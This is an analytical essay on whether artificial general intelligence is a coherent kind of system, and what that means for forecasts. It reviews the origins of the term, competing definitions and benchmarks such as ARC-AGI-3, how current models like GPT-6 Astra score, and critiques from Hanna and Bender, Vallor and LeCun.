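# Is artificial general intelligence a real kind of system or a name for many specialised tools, and what does the answer mean for timelines?

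## Where the term came from and what the dispute is about

In common use, artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. People disagree about the exact definition. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) attribute this to conflicting values, because people who want different things from machines count different abilities as intelligence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both name AGI as their aim. Others doubt that there is any such thing. They see separate skills, such as playing chess, translating and reading X-rays, and expect companies to build and sell these one at a time, so that "AGI" would end up as a loose name for the collection.

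The answer matters for forecasts. If AGI is a real kind of system, some laboratory will build the first one on a particular date, and may for a while be the only one that has it. If AGI is a name for a growing set of tools, there may be no first one, and it may arrive gradually, as industrialisation did in Europe, with no single date to forecast.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's executives suggested this could be the moment when AI matched human ability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft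 had depended on it) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

Two weeks later, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* collected the views of several researchers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said AGI had arrived years before, with the first large language models. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularised the term, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. So people looking at much the same machines disagreed about whether AGI is here now, came a few years ago or has not come yet.

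### Some basic terms

A specialised system, also called narrow AI or just a tool, is an AI system built or trained for one task or field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks. The usual example is a large language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word of a text. The same model can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. Such a model is not necessarily an AGI, because it can handle many tasks and still do much of its work badly.

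Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on material from one field or task. A hospital might train a language model on several thousand of its own X-ray reports so that it drafts new ones in the form its radiologists expect. It seems fair to call the result either a specialised system or a general one adapted to one task, which makes it hard to say which kind of system is winning when the two compete.

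An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or tools. Asked to book a trip, for example, it searches for flights, compares them, fills in the airline's form and checks the confirmation. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated turns. The simplest harness is a loop that runs the code the model has written, returns any error message and prompts it to try again. A speaker on a World Science Festival panel described the harness as classical programming, "loops and conditionals, python interpreters", and credited such work, more than larger models, with most of the progress of the previous couple of years. If that is right, some of the generality people see in current AI belongs to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

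A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Developers have often used the American bar exam as one. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. For example, Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that advanced artificial general intelligence might arrive within the first few decades of the 21st century. That paper contains the earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel has found.

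### The original ambition and the retreat from it

The founders of the field had no separate word for general intelligence in machines, because that was more or less what they meant by "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They admitted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the larger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write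 the programs.

Some of the programs that followed did aim at breadth. The General Problem Solver split a goal into smaller and smaller goals until a simple rule could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and sums in which letters stand for digits, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. But it could not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, blame its rigid method for the narrow range of problems it could solve. They are also unenthusiastic about Cyc, a project from the mid-1980s whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic. The work was so large that the project drifted from its original aim and produced a useful database.

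Expectations, meanwhile, far exceeded what the programs could do. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Researchers turned instead to one domain at a time, such as medical diagnosis, algebra, theorem proving or chess. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, dates this retreat to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of building general intelligence.

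Many of them did not think of this as giving up, because they assumed that solutions to enough separate problems would add up to the whole. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was much less true than their colleagues believed. They argued that the best way to build one ability on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside a larger mind. They offered little evidence for this guess about engineering beyond an appeal to cognitive theory and practical experience. But the present dispute is over the same question of whether a collection of good tools is a step towards a general system or a different thing altogether.

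### Two coinages

Gubrud came to the phrase from outside AI research, while writing about war. He feared that self-replicating factories and intelligent machines would set off an arms race that no government could stop, and he needed a name for machines that could replace people throughout an economy and an army. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take the place of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. His examples were running a mine, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He thought real systems would be only roughly human-like and would probably bypass human equivalence rather than stop at it.

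Goertzel did not know of this paper when the phrase appeared again. According to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book "in 2002 or so" on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people because a chess program is also real AI. He wrote to friends asking for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", though Goertzel did not much love it.

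Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of systems like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the contrasting term, "narrow AI", from Kurzweil. He liked that "AGI" echoed the g factor, the statistical measure of general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to capture. He also saw a problem with the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, but he wrote that some systems can still be more general than others.

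*Artificial general intelligence* is usually cited as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), though Goertzel says it appeared in 2005 and Wang says 2006. Its editors wrote that the work in it had no name and that they were giving it one. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, drew around forty researchers in 2006, and yearly conferences followed from 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel said he had wanted to make it easier to find money and collaborators for his own projects. He also found at the workshop that many AI researchers had been working on general intelligence in private and keeping quiet about it to protect their reputations.

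To those who used it, then, the name stood for the aims of a small and slightly embarrassed minority. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives much the same account to Scientific American: people who thought the field had become fixed on single tasks such as chess wanted to return to its original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, remembers the term as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily separated researchers who said they were pursuing a machine that could do everything, and whose work therefore counted as meaningful, from everyone else, whose aims now looked frivolous. She adds that many of the narrow aims, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence in general. Her criticism is fair, because the people who championed the term in 2006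 did not build the systems that have since put it in the news.

A newer complaint is that the term "AGI" is no longer useful. On this view, it made sense when programmers built nearly every AI system by hand for one application, and the few people attempting something else needed a name for it. Language models don't fit either category well. Developers can train one model to do an immense range of things, but it may answer a doctoral-level question and then fail at something a schoolchild can do, which is hardly what people meant by the term in 2002. These critics would rather ask about particular abilities, such as how well a system handles a new kind of problem after training. Others answer that plenty of useful AI is still narrow, and that a company trying to build AGI is doing something different from one that makes an image generator, so the distinction is worth keeping even if the term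 has become vague.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about AGI often go wrong because someone attacks one claim and takes himself to have refuted another. At least four are in play.

One claim in the dispute is that general intelligence is a coherent property that a system can have more or less of, apart from its skill at any particular task. Musser distinguishes this breadth from level of ability, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general in the sense that Agüera y Arcas cares about. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the claim, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

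A different claim is that specialised tools will cover most tasks before any general system exists. Someone who thinks general intelligence is a coherent idea can still believe this, because a general system looks harder to build.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo is among those who have made a separate claim about the market, that specialised tools will beat a general system when customers can choose between them. Whether they will depends on price and quality. It does not follow from which arrives first, since many products have come late and still taken the market.

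Finally, people conclude that AGI is far off, or that it is not an event at all. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because AGI can only be far off if it will one day arrive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts only the second. He said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and he clearly did not mean that it was distant.

Some AGI researchers distinguished early on between different objections to their work. Wang reports that he and Goertzel, in their introduction to the papers from the 2006 workshop, listed "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and "general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones" separately and answered each.

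A hospital manager might buy one program to read scans, another to draw up the rota and a third to take dictation. If she is sure that each will keep doing its job better and more cheaply than any general system could, she accepts the claim about the market. She can also expect a laboratory to finish a general system next year without contradicting herself, just as she can buy a program to read scans when her doctors can already do far more kinds of things than it can.

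## What the main definitions of AGI measure, and how current systems score

Greg Brockman soon went further than "the AGI era", saying in an interview about GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had named a definition or a test. Whether they were right depends on which of the many definitions or tests is used.

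In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, sort the best-known definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do a task or can learn to do it. The second is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They think every existing definition fails, partly because they deny that humans are general, but their classification is useful even to someone who disagrees.

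Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the choice of tasks explicit with a formula. In slightly simpler notation it is

$$G_D(A) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[\,S(t, A)\,]$$

A is the AI system, working within fixed limits on computing, memory, time and tools. D is a collection of tasks together with how often each one comes up, t is a task drawn from D, and S is the system's score on that task. G is the average score, so it changes when D changes, even if the system stays the same. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that doesn't state D is undefined rather than false.

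An average can also hide complete failure on some tasks. A system that gets full marks on 90 tasks and nothing on the other 10 averages 90%. Majumdar therefore adds a stricter measure, the score the system at least matches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 5%, the same system scores zero because it fails 10% of the tasks.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter made the widest possible choice of tasks in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they meant every environment that a computer could simulate. Their formula is

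$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward stays within a fixed limit, and μ is one of them, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated factory. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) favours simple environments. One that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million. To find Υ, you multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results.

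A chess engine scores badly on this measure because chess is only one of the infinitely many environments it sums over. A collection of a thousand good tools would also score badly, unless something in the collection could cope with an environment that no one had built a tool for. This makes the measure close to the purest statement of the idea that generality is a single property of a single system.

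Nobody can calculate this score. There are infinitely many environments, and no program can work out K for all of them. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and with a contrived enough choice of language, a foolish agent can outscore a sensible one. Legg and Hutter admitted that "various practical challenges" stood between the formula and a working test. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well across such a vast range of environments. That seems a little unfair, because the formula is a scale and a system doesn't need the top score. But it also sets no threshold for AGI.

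No system, including Astra, has a universal intelligence score, and none can have an exact one. The closest thing to a practical version is a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which automatically generates interactive environments and adjusts to the speed and level of whatever is taking it.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that measuring skill was a mistake from the start. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a particular task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules, and neither shows that the resulting system is intelligent. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it does not yet have. Simplified a little, his formula is

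$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

T is a task within a stated scope, θ is the skill level that counts as good enough, and ω is how much we value reaching that level. C is a curriculum, a course of experience that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The fraction is the most important part. Its numerator is the generalisation difficulty, GD, which is large when the situations in the final test differ a lot from those in the curriculum. Its denominator contains the system's priors, P (what it already knew about the task), and its experience, E (what it took in while learning).

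Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. The first has the smaller E and so the higher intelligence. If its programmer gave it the rules and a good strategy in advance, its P is higher and its advantage shrinks. This definition belongs at the "learn" end of Goldfeder and colleagues' map, and a collection of ready-made tools scores poorly under this definition however good the tools are.

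P is hard to measure in practice, because nobody can say how much a language model already knows about a task when its developer keeps the training data secret. To get around this, Chollet built puzzles that need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that every solver starts with about the same relevant knowledge. In the original set, ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. By November 2026 the best models scored 98.5% on that set and 95.8% on its harder successor, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

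The current version, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of hand-made environments with no instructions, rules or stated goals. On each turn, the system receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it must act to find out what the cells represent and how to win.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. To set it, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for each level among the players who completed it. Excluding people who got stuck makes the baseline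 more demanding than typical human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the better set-up and at full reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected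 that even a machine able to finish the games would need far more trial and error than a person. Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes, in which a few characters recorded which mechanism to lengthen, by how much and in what order.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even so, the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite way to win, unlike most things people have to learn. The benchmark also differs from Chollet's formula, because counting actions measures the experience a system needs inside a game but leaves out what the model absorbed in training. The grid puzzles are also a reason for caution, because a model that nobody would call general scored 35.69% on the second set's public leaderboard. The model, described in *ARC Prize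 2026* (Faisal, 2026), was trained from scratch and has 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Whether the model or the harness earned the score

Both of Astra's scores are for the same model. The difference between them lies in the harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model can keep notes from one request to the next, but its private reasoning is discarded. The other harness, called a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue to use its earlier work. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after each action, and that once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the model could no longer see its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material,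 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize is strict because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system around it for one task. A test with Duke University showed how much that human work can contribute. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

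That is good evidence against harnesses with built-in strategies for particular games. It is much weaker evidence against the adapter, which contains no advice about any game and simply lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. When we test people's intelligence, we usually let them remember what they were thinking on earlier moves. This kind of memory also mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

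The title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right. The article corrects an unfair comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which had spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. But Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, so much of Astra's success must come from a better model.

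A good enough harness can also make up for a weaker model. Zeng and colleagues wrote one that has the model express each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In July, two months before Astra, they reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a score neither model reached without the harness. They ran Opus first, then tried Fable on any game where Opus scored below 80 and kept the higher score.

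Most definitions of AGI refer to an AI system. Under those definitions, the harness is part of what is being judged, so the 99.9% counts, but the claim must then be about Astra with its memory attached, not the model alone. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also succeed under the standard conditions, and now publishes both results. Later models have not closed the gap between the two.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
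|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the three later models come from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score if the harness lets it keep its reasoning; otherwise, Claude Fable 5.2 does. With the top scores at or near 100%, ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas and not just apply known ones.

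### Levels of performance and breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not look for a single threshold. They drew a grid, with performance on one side and breadth on the other. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of five levels, which they define by comparison with people:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
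- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" classes AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as superhuman but narrow. When first published in 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI, "emerging AGI". No system had reached "competent AGI", which would need the skill of a median professional at most cognitive tasks, including the ability to learn new ones.

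The grid is useful for describing disagreements like the one in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas, who says AGI came with the first large language models, is talking about the general column. Someone who says AGI hasn't arrived is probably thinking of a higher level in that column.

Placing a particular system on the grid is harder. Morris and colleagues did not fix a list of tasks, so it's unclear which ones "most" refers to. The levels are also percentiles of skilled adults, which few benchmarks report. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer, but that is a share of the tasks and doesn't show how many office workers would do better. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, but it comes from members of the general public playing games that no one plays professionally. Any placement is therefore uncertain, but "competent AGI" is at least a defensible label for Astra,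 and in 2023 it would not have been defensible for any system.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, would probably not grant even that. He told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would "eat my hat" if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right about the failures, but they would not settle the question on DeepMind's grid, because a system can be competent at most tasks and hopeless at a few. They would matter a great deal on Majumdar's stricter measure.

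### Ten abilities of an educated adult

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To score systems against this definition, they took a fixed list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They gave each ability a tenth of the marks and adapted the kind of questions psychologists give to people.

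| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. GPT-5 could discuss a document in front of it, but it did not keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that developers can disguise this weakness with "capability contortions", such as feeding a model enormous amounts of text each time or having it search a database for facts it cannot recall reliably.

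The equal weights are a convenience. There's no strong reason for speed to count as much as reasoning, and if memory were worth half the marks, GPT-5 would look much further from AGI. The total can also mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from yesterday, which would disqualify a person from most jobs. Hendrycks and his co-authors had a single AI in mind, but since the marks simply add up, ten separate programs, each perfect at one ability, would also score 100% between them.

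Astra's published results cover only part of this list. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, and Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, is far beyond what an educated adult could do. Its ARC-AGI-3 results suggest a large gain in on-the-spot reasoning. But the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much Astra still relies on its harness to retain what it has learned, even within one game, and retaining a lesson for months is a separate ability. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some proposed components of general intelligence.

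### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". On the map, this definition is in the corner for doing rather than learning, and for the important part of what humans do. It has the most obvious practical meaning of the definitions, since it is roughly the point at which employers would no longer need most of their staff. It also requires the least generality, because "systems" is plural, and a few hundred specialised products could together satisfy it even if none could do another's job.

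Goldfeder and colleagues list this definition twice in their table of failed definitions. They call it inconsistent in one entry, because a subset of tasks is not general, and impossible to assess in the other, because one would have to test a system against an ever-growing list of tasks. The first entry credits the definition to Morris and colleagues, presumably by mistake.

That list would also keep changing. Once a machine does a job for pennies, the job is no longer worth much, so the work that remains valuable is the work machines cannot yet do. Using the wages and occupations of a past year would fix the list, but the charter doesn't do this. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and "what societies choose to reward". Care for a sick parent would count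 if an agency provided it, but not if a relative provided it unpaid at home.

OpenAI has a test, GDPval, that comes close to its definition of AGI. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a colleague's, without knowing which is which. But according to an EconoTimes (2026) article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the model. The company therefore did not publish the result most relevant to its own definition in the same month that its president said AGI had come.

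Astra's other results are mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, by 72.6% to 65.7%, and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 75 for Sol. On two demanding tests for agents, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, Astra scored 59.3% and 41.4%. TNW reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis found Astra better than Sol at long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. The two models tied on the firm's overall index.

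These results don't show that any system outperforms people at most paid work. They don't quite rule it out either, because most of the percentages have no human score for comparison, and most people might also fail some of the tasks.

### What counts as evidence about Astra

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with as many proposed tests of general intelligence as it could find. One, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Others require it to earn a university degree or hold down an ordinary job. For Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the Society had to rely on evidence about earlier GPT models. The Society says that there is no generally accepted test. In its comparison, Astra is excellent at mathematics but much less reliable at long practical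 tasks.

TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five numbers had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Variation of that size would hardly affect the contrast between 97.6% and 41.4%, but it might well change the ranking of two models with close scores.

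Within days of the declarations, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that it used Astra only to formalise and check it. The AGI Society therefore treats the proof as evidence about what OpenAI is developing, not about what Astra can do.

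A claim that Astra is an AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do. Combining the best results from each of a company's models could describe a system that is good at everything but doesn't exist, just as a university's staff may know law, surgery and Sanskrit between them without any one person knowing all three.

Someone who thinks AGI is a name for a collection of tools could reasonably object to the rule, because they would measure the staff as a whole, including both OpenAI models. The charter's plural "systems" would allow this, although Brockman and Huang spoke about one model.

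### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

The most serious argument that AGI has arrived appeared as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued that the language models of the time already had human-level general intelligence. Between them they work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

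They begin with a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then ask what we require of people before we call them intelligent. We don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since everyone makes mistakes and even Einstein didn't speak Mandarin. They argue that a machine also doesn't have to think the way we do or be superintelligent, and that without these requirements there is strong evidence that current systems meet the definition. GPT-4.5 passed for a human in 73% of conversations in a 2025 Turing test, more often than the real humans did, and later models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped with research.

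Much of the article answers objections. Language models have no bodies, but the article replies that a person who cannot move or speak is still intelligent. Models also invent facts, which it compares to people's false memories. They need far more data than a child does, but the article argues that how efficiently someone acquired an ability is separate from whether they have it.

That last reply puts Chen and his co-authors at odds with Chollet, who defines intelligence as learning efficiency. No benchmark could settle this, because they disagree about what to measure. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the article on different grounds, citing Wozniak's coffee test to argue that language alone is not enough. Chen and his co-authors could answer that their claim was about cognitive tasks and that making coffee is largely a physical task.

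I find their argument strongest against people who keep raising the standard, and weaker on jobs. If a system could do almost every cognitive task that a person can, I would expect employers to give it most of their desk work. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, seven months and several models later, does not suggest that systems are that capable. One can reply that the typical person would not score well on it either.

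### The objection that the word is a marketing label

Some critics think trying to define and measure AGI is misguided because the term was never meant to identify anything specific. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague signifier whose definitions mostly suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They argue that the term inspires awe, much as "AI" did before advertisers overused it. In their view, this awe attracts private and public money, and helps to excuse companies from regulation and governments from dealing with problems such as homelessness and climate change now. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agrees. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

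The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. She argues that researchers now explain intelligence as a range of separate capabilities, and that the older concept no longer refers to anything real.

4gravitons' reply to Vallor, *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, accepts Vallor's scientific point but compares AGI to a word processor. No scientific theory unites spelling, layout and printing, yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. Similarly, AGI could be a product that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

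We can also sort clear cases with vague words. We can all tell that some men are bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Deep Blue was not an AGI on any definition in this section, and a machine that could learn any job as quickly as a good recruit, and then do it better, would be one on nearly all of them. Any reasonable choice of tasks gives the same answer in cases like these, so Majumdar's claim that the term is undefined until someone specifies the tasks is too strong for them.

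Astra, however, is a borderline case, so Hanna and Bender have a good point. A company can describe such a system using whichever definition is most flattering, while its customers may have another in mind. Brockman pointed to a test of learning new games and to Astra's skill with spreadsheets and forms, but a listener who knew only the charter's definition might have concluded that machines now outperform people at most paid work.

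One remedy is to agree on the tasks before anyone knows the results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, did this with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten very different tasks, including learning a new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus returned to that list when he replied to Huang.

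## The argument that no intelligence is general, and the replies

Marcus's list, like the other tests, assumes that a machine could have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which makes no sense because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

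LeCun had already expressed this view in a talk in Paris that February, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. He called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that his team at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. He made the case at greatest length in his February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues.

### LeCun's case

The argument starts with natural selection, which favoured the skills that kept our ancestors alive in the physical world. People are very good at those skills. Walking feels easier to us than chess, yet engineers found it much easier to build a machine that plays chess than one that walks. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. LeCun thinks walking feels simple only because evolution built us to do it.

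Outside that range, people do badly. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he isn't actually good at chess, only good compared with other people, because a programmer can now write a much stronger player without great difficulty. LeCun explained on the podcast that a chess player has to search a branching tree of possible moves, and the brain is too slow and has too little memory to search very far.

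The last step in the argument is meant to explain why we don't notice that human intelligence is specialised. Fast Company (2025) quotes LeCun as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems we cannot imagine. If people only ever think of problems that suit the human mind, their intelligence will seem general to them.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider a more careful claim, that people are general because a person can train for anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They find this closer to the truth but still don't call human intelligence general because, they argue, people adapt well only to the kinds of task evolution prepared them for.

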